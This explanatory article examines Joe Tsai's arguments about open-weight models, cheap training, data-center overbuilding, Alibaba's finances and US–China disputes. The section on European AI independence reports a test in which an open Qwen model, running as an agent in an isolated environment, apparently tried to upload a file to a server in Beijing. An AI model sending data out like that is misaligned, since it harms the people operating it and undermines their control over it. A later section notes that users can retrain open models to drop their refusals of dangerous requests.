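# Joe Tsai on AI: open models, the data-center bubble and US–China competition

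## Joe Tsai, Alibaba and the Apple agreement

Joe Tsai (蔡崇信, Cai Chongxin) is a co-founder and the chairman of Alibaba Group, a Chinese company that runs some of the country's largest online marketplaces and a large cloud computing business. Alibaba also develops Qwen, a family of AI models that it mostly gives away. In 2025 Tsai argued that cheap training devalues proprietary models, that data-center building in the United States showed the start of a bubble, and that adopting AI quickly matters more than having the strongest model. In February 2026 he said there was no bubble. All of these claims concern markets in which Alibaba buys, sells or competes.

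### From tax law to Alibaba

Tsai grew up in Taiwan and at 13 went to Lawrenceville, a boarding school in New Jersey. In an interview that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in March, he recalled that he had spent the year before memorizing English vocabulary and still could not put a sentence together. He then earned two degrees at Yale, one in economics and East Asian studies and one in law, which HKU Business School dates to 1986 and 1990. According to Alibaba Group's official biography, *Joe Tsai*, he next spent three years as a tax lawyer at Sullivan & Cromwell in New York, served as general counsel of a small buyout firm, and worked for four years as a private equity investor in Asia for Investor AB, which belongs to Sweden's Wallenberg family.

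In 1999 Tsai met Jack Ma, a former teacher who wanted to connect Chinese manufacturers with foreign buyers over the internet. Ma had a website and a domain name but had not yet incorporated a company. Tsai told his Stanford audience that he could not understand the business plan and joined Alibaba because of Ma himself. He was chief operating officer for three months before Ma made him chief financial officer, a position he held until 2013.

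One episode from those years helps explain how he later talked about data centers. In the early 2000s, Ma decided to challenge eBay in China with a consumer marketplace, Taobao, over the fierce objections of Alibaba's chief technology officer. Tsai says he could not judge whether the strategy was right, so he limited the damage if it failed by setting Taobao up as a joint venture, half owned by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Alibaba bought out SoftBank's half some years later, which he calls the best decision the company ever made. He came to AI as a financier with no research background, and he asks who will lose money if the customers don't come.

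Tsai, previously executive vice chairman, succeeded Daniel Zhang as chairman of Alibaba on 10 September 2023, the date that Alibaba Group (2023) had set when it announced the succession that June. Eddie Wu, another co-founder, replaced Zhang as chief executive the same day. Some accounts, including Fortune's *Joe Tsai*, describe Tsai as "returning" as chairman, but he had not held the post before.

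### Two businesses instead of six

Wu runs the company, and Tsai has never been its chief executive. Wu also took charge of the cloud division on the day of the handover, as Alibaba Group (2023) told the Hong Kong stock exchange. When Alibaba formed the AI unit Token Foundry in June 2026, Wu took direct control of it too, according to PYMNTS's *Alibaba CEO Takes Direct Control of New AI Business Unit* (2026). Tsai therefore speaks about AI as the chairman and former finance chief, who knows what the company is paying for and why, rather than as the executive who directs the work on Qwen.

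Earlier in 2023 Alibaba had reorganized into six business groups, each free to seek outside funding or its own stock market listing, as TechNode (2023) reported. When Tsai and Wu took over, Alibaba still planned to spin off its cloud business under separate management. It dropped that plan in November 2023, citing US restrictions on the export of advanced chips. Cloud computing then became one of the group's two central businesses, alongside e-commerce.

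Tsai is often asked about this as his own decision, but at Stanford he said, "I wouldn't say I made the decision," and described it as the joint choice of a new management team that included Wu. He called the previous approach of going to investors with six divisions "stupid" because an investor would immediately ask which of them management really cared about. The new team chose the areas where it meant to be strong and gave them the best people and most of the capital. It then set about selling the rest, or at least keeping it from taking up managers' time.

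Alibaba kept its food delivery service, Ele.me, even though it had about 20% of its market against a competitor's 70% and investors wanted to know when Alibaba would get out. Tsai argued that the business mattered for its courier network, not its meals. Couriers who can reach a customer in 30 minutes could one day deliver clothes and phones, he said, and a company that sold such a network would struggle to get it back.

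The cloud business also needed to change. It had developed around CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. AI runs mostly on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel, and the new management bet that demand for cloud computing would come from AI.

### Qwen and some basic terms

A large language model such as Qwen consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers by running huge amounts of text and other data through the model. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The developer pays for training before the model earns anything, while the cost of inference grows with use. A model can therefore be expensive to train and cheap to run, or the reverse.

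Developers then choose whether to publish the weights. If they do, anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, and it is called an open-weight model. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers can use it only through the developer's service. Tsai usually calls open-weight models "open source". The term is loose because companies that release weights often withhold the training data and the full method, so outsiders can run and adapt the model but cannot rebuild it. A frontier model, open or closed, is one of the most capable at a given time.

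Alibaba began work on transformers, the design behind today's language models, in 2019, about three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Tsai concedes that the company did not put enough resources into the work until ChatGPT got everybody's attention. By March 2026, according to his Stanford interviewer, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. Download counts overstate use, because one developer can download a model many times and may never use it.

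Hyperscalers are the companies that run cloud computing at the largest scale, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They own data centers around the world and rent out the machines inside. Alibaba is the nearest Chinese equivalent. The same interviewer ranked its cloud business fourth in the world, with 40% of the Chinese market. The business started about 17 years ago, when Alibaba's shopping sites had outgrown the software that managed their computers and the company wrote its own for internal use.

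Tsai calls a company with this spread of businesses "full-stack", meaning that it supplies computing infrastructure, models and applications. Alibaba has the data centers, Qwen, and a consumer app also called Qwen. Tsai does not claim that anyone planned this. He said at Stanford that each layer got more money once it had shown some success, and that in hindsight the process looks "haphazard". Ye (2026) reported in *‘We’re all in’* that at the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2026, Tsai presented the spread as a strategy of investing in every layer and leaving the question of which will win until later.

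### What Alibaba stands to gain

Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and rents out the machines people need to run them. If models become cheap and interchangeable, its closed-model competitors lose their main source of income, while Alibaba loses little. Tsai therefore has a commercial reason to say that closed models are losing value and to tell governments to prefer open ones. He was still doing so in October 2026, when he told an audience in Turin that open-source models were Europe's only route to AI sovereignty, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Joe Tsai*.

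Alibaba is also a large buyer of chips, so US export controls raise its costs and limit what it can build. It competes with the American hyperscalers for cloud customers and investors' money, so when Tsai warns that they are overbuilding, he is warning about competitors. He also defends Alibaba's own heavy spending on data centers when he says there is no bubble. His arguments nearly always serve his own interests. That doesn't make him wrong, and someone who has to pay for data centers may know more about them than most commentators.

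Tsai personally bought 720,000 Alibaba shares in Hong Kong on 25 August 2026 for about HK$82 million, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba chair buys another 720,000 company HK shares* (2026). Two days earlier, Alibaba had launched a sale of new shares at a steep discount to raise HK$80 billion (about $10.2 billion) for AI.

Alibaba also bought the *South China Morning Post*, Hong Kong's leading English-language newspaper, in 2015, and Tsai chairs its board. The paper has published an op-ed by him and regularly reports on his speeches, as in Ye's article from Paris. Its reports are a usable record of what he said but a poor source of criticism of it.

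### The Apple agreement

Apple Intelligence is the set of AI features built into Apple's phones and computers, such as writing tools, summaries and a more capable Siri. It first appeared in the United States with iOS 18.1. iPhone owners in mainland China did not get it, because China restricts foreign AI technology and Apple needed Chinese partners to offer the service there.

On 13 February 2025, at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, Tsai confirmed that Apple had talked to several Chinese companies and chosen Alibaba as a partner. *Alibaba teams up with Apple to roll out AI features for iPhones* (Fan, 2025) cites media reports that Apple had also considered DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up whose cheap and capable models had startled the industry a few weeks earlier, but decided that it lacked the staff and experience to support Apple's many customers. Apple did not give that reason publicly.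 If the reports are right, Alibaba's ability to serve a very large number of people mattered more than the quality of its Qwen models. Apple was also choosing only among Chinese suppliers, so its choice is not evidence that Qwen is as good as the American models.

Very little happened for the next 17 months. In July 2026 China's cyberspace regulator registered Apple's on-device AI service, and Tate (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, named Alibaba and the search company Baidu as the reported partners. A consumer launch needed further clearance. By mid-October the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had issued permits for Apple to put Qwen and a second Alibaba model, Tongyi Wanxiang, on its phones. ChinaTechNews (2026) reported the permits in *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3*, based on reporting by the *South China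 Morning Post*.

On 31 October, Apple announced that developers in China would get the features for testing from 4 November, and the public would get them in December with iOS 27.3. MacRumors' *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Apple Intelligence to China* (2026) confirms that the test version arrived on time. As of 2 December, the public release had not yet happened but was due that month, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026).

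Qwen will have a limited role on the phone. China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) reports that Siri can pass questions to Qwen when they call for broader knowledge, and that users can ask about a photo or document. "Compose with Qwen" drafts text and makes images, and an "Ask Qwen" button in the camera identifies objects and places. All of these features are optional. The release does not include the more advanced Siri that Apple unveiled in 2026. The agreement still puts Alibaba's model on one of the country's best-known phones, and users can sign in with an existing Qwen account.

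### Allegations in Washington

In May 2025, well before the launch, the *New York Times* reported that the White House and the House of Representatives' select committee on China had questioned Apple about the agreement, including what data would pass to Alibaba. One concern was that iPhone users would help a Chinese company improve its AI. The terms published in October 2026 partly address this. Apple says the phone will ask permission before it sends a question, document or image to Qwen, and Alibaba says it will not train its models on the requests or the replies. These are the companies' own promises, and they leave open what the Chinese authorities could require Alibaba to hand over.

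In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo alleging that Alibaba had helped the Chinese military with operations against targets in the United States, in part by giving it access to customer data. The newspaper could not verify the claims, and Alibaba called them completely false.

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies. Congress ordered the list in 2021, and it covers firms that the military controls as well as firms that the Pentagon believes contribute to China's defense industry. Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD*, that the Pentagon said Alibaba supports the defense industrial base because it is affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the civilian ministry that oversees China's technology and industrial policy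 and later issued the permits for Apple's phones. This is much milder than the memo's allegation, so the listing is not a finding that the memo was correct. The Pentagon said the same about Baidu and the carmaker BYD, and the list grew from roughly 130 names to 188.

A company on the Pentagon's list can still do business in the United States, but it cannot win defense contracts and its reputation suffers. Alibaba sued in federal court in San Jose within about two weeks. *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026) reports that the company argued the designation has "no basis in fact or law" and that the Pentagon had not followed a fair process. Alibaba also told the court that it was losing US backers.

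So far Alibaba has won on a side issue in the case. A new law barred the Pentagon from doing business with any company that lobbies for a listed firm, and Washington's biggest lobbying firms hurried to drop Alibaba. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Alibaba wins reprieve from US lobbying ban* that in early July a judge temporarily let the company have its lobbyists back while considering whether the ban was constitutional. On 26 October the court ordered the government to stop enforcing the ban in Alibaba's case, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026).

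The order left Alibaba on the list. *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that from 2027 the restrictions should also cover listed companies' products and services that the Pentagon buys through other suppliers. An American defense contractor that has built something on Alibaba's cloud would then have a reason to move it.

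## DeepSeek, cheap models and the case for releasing Qwen openly

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It performed about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. DeepSeek published the weights and charged a small fraction of OpenAI's price, and technology shares fell. In mid-February Tsai gave his view of the episode twice within days, in an op-ed for the *South China Morning Post* and on stage in Dubai.

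### The argument of February 2025

In *Rethinking AI development*, Tsai wrote that DeepSeek's papers suggested engineers could train and run a large language model for far less than "brute-force training" required. Until then, he wrote, only a few companies had competed to build the smartest model, each spending $60 billion to $80 billion a year on computing. If engineering can replace much of that spending, more companies can build good models. Some will publish the weights, so small firms can use a strong model without training one. Companies will then compete over the applications they build on top of models, and investors will follow the revenue. The op-ed, which Malaysia SME reprinted as *It is no longer about who has the most advanced AI model*, concludes that building the smartest AI "in a vacuum" will end up being worth almost nothing.

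In Dubai, Tsai made a different and sharper claim. Liu (2025), in *DeepSeek Shows Value of Open-Source AI, Alibaba Chairman Says*, quotes him as saying that if anyone's only purpose is to develop a closed system, "the value of that endeavor is approaching zero". The op-ed is about intelligence that nobody uses, which few people would dispute is as worthless in an open model as in a closed one. The Dubai remark is the one worth testing because it is about keeping a model closed.

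Tsai compares training a frontier model to educating a child to postgraduate level, which takes 25 years or more and a lot of books and teachers. If the aim were to raise a Nobel Prize winner, only a handful of rich parents could take part. But he argues that it matters more to raise useful and productive young people, and that a shop assistant can be very good with customers without a doctorate in physics. Similarly, an online store's AI shopping assistant doesn't need a trillion parameters.

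The analogy leaves out that a trained model can be copied, whereas a Nobel laureate can do only one job at a time. A company can run millions of copies and spread the cost of training over all of them, so the smartest model may be worth paying for even if very few companies can afford to train it. Copying also helps Tsai's case for open weights, because once one rich company publishes its model's weights, everyone else can get the model for free.

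### What DeepSeek charged and what it spent

Model companies charge by the token, a chunk of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. Zhang (2025), in *'DeepSeek Has Taught Us Value of Open Source'*, gives R1's prices as 1 yuan ($0.14) per million input tokens and 16 yuan ($2.20) per million output tokens. The 1 yuan price applied only to text DeepSeek had recently processed and could reuse. New input cost 4 yuan, or about $0.55. For o1, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, about 27 times R1's prices for new input and output.

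Some of that gap came from DeepSeek's engineering and some from OpenAI's freedom to charge a high price while it had little competition. The prices alone don't show how much each contributed.

HKU Business School's *Clash of Great Powers in the Field of Generative AI* credits DeepSeek with matching OpenAI's capability at a tenth of the training cost, using 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The best-known figure for DeepSeek's training cost, $5.6 million, comes from its technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1. DeepSeek multiplied about 2.8 million hours of chip use by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. According to the report, this covers only the official training of V3 and leaves out earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excludes salaries, the price of buying the chips, and the further training that turned V3 into R1. It is a mistake to compare $5.6 million with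 the tens of billions that an American company spends on data centers in a year, because those data centers also run experiments and serve customers.

The low figure is still roughly the relevant one for a company that copies a published recipe, since it can skip much of the failed research. This supports Tsai's claim that capable models will spread, but it also raises the question of who will pay for the research if everyone can copy the result.

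Tsai's underlying point about engineering has support from Anthropic, a closed-model company. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of the training compute had typically been too high.

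Outside researchers have to infer this kind of progress. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* scores models on a common scale and compares the scores with the computing power used in training. A statistical analysis then separates the improvement due to more computing from the improvement due to better methods. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimate the gain from better methods at about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that costs $60 million to train today would cost about $10 million in a year.

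But Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company needs a lot of it to find the better methods, and a closed laboratory can keep what it finds to itself. So Tsai was right that engineering makes models much cheaper, but this helps closed developers as much as open ones.

### Are models becoming interchangeable?

Tsai's conclusion depends on commoditization, in which competing products become interchangeable, so their makers can charge little above cost. Cheap training makes a closed model worthless only if customers think a free one is about as good.

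In Dubai, Tsai described a race in which each new model beats some competitors until another company launches a better one. When the lead changes that often, no company can charge much for having the best model. There has been a price war. *Alibaba slashes Qwen AI model price during US working hours* (Shen, 2026) reported that Alibaba cut the price of Qwen on Qoder, its coding platform, to win business during the American working day.

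But the price gap between leading American and Chinese models has narrowed. Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026 at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for overseas users (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). These prices were 40% and 24% of what Anthropic charged for Opus 5, according to *阿里正式发布Qwen3.8 其中最大尺寸模型Qwen3.8-Max预计下周开源* (祝, 2026), which implies that Opus 5 cost $5 and $25. Anthropic's output tokens therefore cost about four times as much as Alibaba's, whereas o1's had cost 27 times as much as R1's. The gap narrowed partly because Alibaba charged more than DeepSeek had. In China, Qwen3.8-Max cost 36 yuan per million output tokens, more than double R1's price.

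Qwen4-Max, which followed in November, costs $1.50 and $4.50. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, cites an analysis by the business site FourWeekMBA that puts the model's output price 91% below that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Customers who pay several times as much for a closed American model presumably think it is better, or at least that it would be hard to replace.

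Test results suggest why. Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on one coding test, DeepSWE, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. On another, Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 48.5 and Opus scored 59.6. A customer could swap one model for the other on some jobs but would get worse results on others.

Anthropic's revenue is the strongest evidence against the Dubai remark. The company sells access to closed models, and its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, so Tsai could reply that revenue isn't profit. But the company had made an operating profit the quarter before, and it blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, which companies sign when demand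 exceeds their computing capacity.

He could also point to the word "only". Anthropic sells coding tools and agents as well as models, so developing a closed system is not its only purpose. That would defend the remark but make it trivial, because it would apply to hardly any company.

Tsai also predicted in Dubai that people would start moving money from computing infrastructure to applications. Within weeks, Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, as Alizila's *Alibaba Chairman Joe Tsai on AI* reported.

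### How a free model earns money

The Next Web's *Alibaba unveils Qwen3.8-Max, its most capable model, closing on Moonshot in size* describes open weights as a way to attract developers and bring their work to Alibaba Cloud, which charges for computing regardless of the model's price.

Tsai wrote in his op-ed that anyone could run an open model in a data center or on a laptop. That is true of small models, and Alibaba has published many. Alizila's *Joe Tsai on Alibaba’s AI Leadership* gives the range for its Qwen2.5 models as 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. But Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba's largest free model, has 2.4 trillion. At one byte per parameter, its weights fill 2.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of any single AI chip. Few small companies own the equipment to run it, so most of those that want to use it will have to pay somebody else to run it.

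Customers can run Qwen's weights on Amazon's machines, in which case Alibaba may earn nothing. Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that when Tsai returned to Dubai in February 2026, he said firms that only make models struggle to earn money from giving them away, while full-stack companies such as Alibaba and Google can earn it elsewhere, for example by selling cloud services. He said Alibaba makes money from Qwen when customers train, develop and run their models on its infrastructure.

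This changes Tsai's 2025 argument. He had learned "the value of open source" from DeepSeek's success, but DeepSeek mainly makes models, which by his new account puts it in the weaker position. Google, his example of a company in a strong position, keeps its best Gemini models closed. If owning the whole stack matters most, a company can do well with open or closed models.

Alibaba's cloud revenue grew by 34% in the September quarter of 2025. PYMNTS reports that by May 2026 AI products brought in 30% of the cloud division's revenue, and Eddie Wu expected them to pass half in about a year. These figures don't show that free models brought in the customers. According to the Financial Times' *China’s Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI* (April 2026), most of Alibaba's AI-related cloud revenue came from leasing GPUs, which customers may want whether or not they use Qwen.

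### Qwen's reach

Developers are clearly using the open releases. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported in August that Alibaba had published more than 460 open models and that developers had made over 300,000 models adapted from Qwen. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, counted 418 million downloads in 2026 for Google and 227 million for Meta. The figure of 3 billion downloads is Alibaba's own and may cover more than one website, so the comparison is rough. Hugging Face described Qwen as part of "the default workflow" of developers choosing a model to adapt.

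According to 李 (2026), in *AI被闭源控制不能普及怎么办？*, Tsai gave newer totals at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November: more than 470 models, over 4 billion downloads and more than 330,000 derivatives. Derivatives are the better measure because each one takes some work to make. Alibaba had counted 90,000 derivatives in February 2025. Capable open models have spread widely, as Tsai expected, and much of that spread is due to Alibaba.

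### The turn to paid models

The Financial Times reported that Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead and a leading advocate of open release, had left Alibaba after disagreements over strategy. Senior managers had pressed Lin about the resources going into free models, especially after three Chinese competitors, MiniMax, Zhipu and Moonshot, released models around the Lunar New Year that were better at coding. A person familiar with the strategy told the newspaper that Lin's team had concentrated on benchmark rankings and open source, "which doesn't provide value for the cloud business". Tsai had said nearly the opposite in Dubai two months earlier.

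Alibaba declined to comment on the report. But Wu had told investors in March that selling access to models, charged by usage, would become a key driver of the cloud business. Those sales were still small and low-margin at the time. Zhou Jingren, formerly the cloud division's chief technology officer, took over the AI team to bring model development into line with revenue.

Caixin Global's *Alibaba overhauls its AI strategy in high-stakes agent race* (2026) traces Alibaba's trouble to its assumption that profits would follow as people used more tokens. Agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, did increase token use very quickly, but Qwen 3.5 lagged behind the start-ups in programming, one of the main things people wanted agents for. This counts against the op-ed's claim that the smartest model hardly matters, but it doesn't show that closed models win, since Moonshot publishes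 weights too.

The most capable Qwen models have mostly been closed. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* lists Qwen3-Max, from 2025, as closed, so the practice began before the 2026 reorganization. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* lists Qwen3.6-Plus, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Max as closed too, while Alibaba released the weaker Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B openly. Alibaba also began charging for Qwen Code, a programming tool.

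In August Alibaba reversed course and published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its strongest model at the time, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* confirms. Moonshot had announced a larger open model, Kimi K3, a few weeks before. In November Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed. The company seems to decide model by model, perhaps taking into account which models its competitors release openly.

Qwen4-Max also shows how a closed model can benefit from the engineering Tsai admired in DeepSeek. On Alibaba's internal test of office work, the average cost of a task fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67. The list price per token fell by only a quarter, so if Alibaba calculated the task costs from list prices, the new model needed about half as many tokens.

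### Open models and European independence

In March 2025 Tsai said the contest that mattered was between open and closed models, rather than between nations. By October 2026 he was arguing for open models on national grounds. He said in Turin that no country wants to depend entirely on another's technology, because a change of government could cut off the supply. IT之家's *阿里巴巴蔡崇信：开源是欧洲发展AI的最佳选择* (2026) reports that he advised Europe to build its own computing infrastructure, run and train models there, and use the data held by its large industrial companies. According to Constantin, he told the audience that open source was "the only way to go".

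The danger he describes is real. Rai mentions a brief ban on overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026. A European company that relied on that model had no way around the ban, but it could have kept running a model whose weights it had already downloaded.

National Technology News' *Alibaba shakes up AI leadership team to refocus on revenue-generating models* notes that the training data for Qwen is not public. Qwen is therefore open-weight but not fully open source. Europeans can't produce its successor from what Alibaba has released, so they depend on Alibaba to keep publishing new versions. Tsai told the Wuzhen conference that AI could spread only through open source, and 13 days later Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without open weights.

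"Only" is also too strong, because a closed model that a European company built and ran in Europe would be just as safe from a foreign government. Tsai's better argument is that starting from somebody else's open model would be much cheaper for Europe. Whichever model it chose, Europe would probably still need American chips.

Alibaba has a business interest in the advice. Two weeks before the Turin talk, it announced new data-center regions in Finland, the Netherlands and Turkey (Euronews, *Alibaba to open new cloud regions in Finland, Netherlands and Turkey*, 2026). But Tsai also praised Europe's own specialist AI cloud companies, which compete with Alibaba for the same customers. He prefers to describe openness as a matter of philosophy. 陈 (2026), in *阿里巴巴蔡崇信最新发声：AI将变成隐性基础设施*, reports that he compared it to a top university that admits students from around the world and gives them financial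 aid.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research center are testing Chinese models alongside American and European ones.

Tsai said at Wuzhen that a company can keep its data safe by running an open model in its own data center. In ordinary use, this keeps the data away from the model's developer. But in October Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Alibaba, said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. A model's weights are only numbers and can't contact a server by themselves, but when the model runs as an agent, the software around it carries out the commands it generates. The owner of the data center therefore has to control what that software may do.

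### Weights that nobody can recall

Publishing weights also carries risks that Tsai's argument leaves out. The developer of a closed model can watch for people using it to plan a cyberattack or make a weapon, and block them. It can also correct a fault for every user at once. A developer that publishes weights can't do any of this for the copies people run themselves. Users can also retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, usually for a tiny fraction of the original training cost. These risks grow as open models become more capable, so the progress Tsai welcomes also strengthens the case against releasing them.

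Tsai did not answer it in the op-ed or in his reported remarks in Dubai, Turin and Wuzhen. In Wuzhen he said that solving AI's ethical and governance problems would take cooperation from all sides, but he discussed only the safety of customers' data.

Fu Hongyu, a colleague of Tsai's who heads AI governance research at Alibaba's in-house institute, came closer to a reply in July 2026, arguing that governments should focus on strengthening their cyber defenses and that Chinese open models had shown promise for this work. 蔡 (2026) reported the remarks in *阿里研究院人工智能治理中心主任傅宏宇：摒弃“价格战”表象，开源生态与敏捷治理将重塑AI产业格局*. The argument is reasonable where defenders can find and repair flaws with the same models that attackers use. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because software updates can't fix the human body's vulnerabilities.

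Alibaba said that for Qwen4-Max it had removed training data meant to improve the model's attack skills and added safety training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Removing the data would probably help even with an open model, since users would have to supply the missing knowledge themselves. But Alibaba is keeping Qwen4-Max on its own servers, where it can also cut off anyone who misuses it. It cannot do that with the copies of Qwen3.8-Max that people downloaded in August.

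## Whether AI data centers are being overbuilt

After DeepSeek's release, Tsai argued that companies can build good models for far less money. If he is right, they may not need all the data centers they are planning. At an HSBC investment summit in Hong Kong on 25 March 2025, he said he was starting to see "the beginning of some kind of bubble" in data centers.

### The warning in Hong Kong

Two months earlier, OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the investment firm MGX had launched Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers in the United States. Tsai said he was astounded by such numbers and did not think them "entirely necessary". He thought people were investing ahead of the demand they could see because they expected much more later. Meyer (2025) reported in *Alibaba’s chair issues ‘bubble’ warning about U.S. AI investments* that Tsai left his listeners to judge whether that expectation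 was correct.

Tsai was firmer about data centers built "on spec", short for speculation, before anyone has contracted to use them. He said some projects from new funds and developers had started raising money without "uptake" agreements, in which a customer commits to use or pay for capacity. Meyer explains that these agreements would be with large AI companies such as Microsoft, Google or Alibaba itself.

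News agencies differed on which countries Tsai had in mind. *Alibaba says to restart hiring, sees signs of start of AI bubble*, a Reuters report by Wu and Li, stressed the huge American announcements. Bloomberg's account, published in The Edge Malaysia as *Alibaba's Tsai warns of 'bubble' in AI data centre build-out* (2025), described a rush to build "from the US to Asia" and mentioned new server farms in India and Malaysia. American numbers astounded Tsai, but in the remarks that both agencies quote, he named no country when he criticized building on spec.

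People use the word "bubble" for several different problems. There may be too little work for the data centers, leaving machines idle. Investors may overpay for shares in AI companies even if every machine is busy. Or lenders and funds may finance a building that has no customer, and lose their money if none comes. Tsai was mainly warning about investment in buildings without customers. He also suspected that companies were planning too much capacity, but he was less sure of that. Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, had raised the separate worry about share prices in January. He compared the moment to 1998 or 1999 and said some people were confusing the success of a technology with the success of investments in it.

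The warning also suited Alibaba, which had announced a Qwen model the day before that was small enough to run on a powerful desktop computer. Meyer thought Tsai's remarks might contain "a hint of a taunt" at American competitors that were spending much more.

### What an empty data center costs

The missing agreements matter because a data center's owner must pay for it whether or not anyone uses it. In an invented example, a data center costs $2.5 billion a year, mostly for chips, buildings and interest, and brings in $3.5 billion when full, for a profit of $1 billion. It breaks even at about 71% use. At 50% use, it brings in $1.75 billion and loses $0.75 billion. The owner can't save the unused hours and sell them later, and the chips lose value as newer ones come out.

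Now suppose a customer agrees, before construction starts, to pay for 80% of the capacity whether it uses it or not. The owner is sure of $2.8 billion a year and a profit of $0.3 billion. If the customer then uses only half the center, it pays $1.05 billion for idle machines. The center is as empty as before, but the customer bears the loss instead of the owner and its lenders. Microsoft could afford that, but a start-up might run out of money just when the owner needed its payments.

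If many companies build at once and rents fall by 30%, the same center loses money even when full, because it brings in only $2.45 billion. An uptake agreement protects the owner against this only if it also fixes the price.

### Alibaba's own spending

A month before the summit, Alibaba pledged at least 380 billion yuan over three years, or about 127 billion yuan ($17.5 billion) a year. Stargate's $500 billion over four years comes to $125 billion a year, about seven times as much. But Stargate's figure was a target that several companies shared and still had to finance, while Alibaba was promising its own money.

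Alibaba kept roughly to its pledged pace at first. Alibaba (2025) reported in November that it had put about 120 billion yuan into AI and cloud infrastructure over four quarters. It then sped up, with capital spending of 67.8 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2026 and 50.5 billion in the September quarter. The total for those two quarters was almost as much as it had spent on AI and cloud in the earlier four.

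Reuters' *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending* (2026) reported the effect on profit in August. TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026) gives a slightly larger fall because it counts only profit belonging to ordinary shareholders.

Constantin reports that Tsai, speaking in Turin in October, said Alibaba paid for AI with about $25 billion a year of free cash flow from e-commerce, meaning the cash that business brings in minus its capital spending. But Alibaba's capital spending over the two quarters was about $17.5 billion, an annual rate of $35 billion, so the e-commerce cash no longer covers it. The group as a whole had a free cash inflow of 73.9 billion yuan in the year to March 2025. Alibaba (2026) reported an outflow of 46.6 billion yuan for the following year, which it attributed to both its fast-delivery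 business and the cloud. Another 79 billion yuan flowed out over the next two quarters. At the end of June 2026, Alibaba (2026) still had 474.5 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments, enough for about three years at that rate.

In Alibaba's latest results, from 19 November, net profit tripled to 64.5 billion yuan, but 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, attributes much of the increase to gains on investments. Adjusted profit, which excludes such gains, was 19.9 billion, below the 26.6 billion that analysts expected. Cloud revenue grew by 53% to 61 billion yuan, and the cloud division earned an adjusted operating profit of 8.8 billion. The division that develops Qwen and its apps lost 10.5 billion. Together, the two AI businesses lost about 1.7 billion yuan in the quarter, while e-commerce earned 38.9 billion.

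Chief executive Eddie Wu defends the spending, saying Alibaba has to build computing capacity before it can grow. In August he told investors that the AI spending should break even within three years. This is investing ahead of demand, the practice that worried Tsai in Hong Kong. Alibaba is more likely to find customers than a new fund is, since it already runs a large cloud business, and it can use some of the machines itself. But it hasn't found customers for all the capacity it plans. In September Wu set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers by 2032. 钛媒体's *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作”* (2026), a commentary on the plan, cites forecasts from Goldman Sachs and others that put current capacity at about 4 to 6 gigawatts, and argues that Wu must first find uses for the rest.

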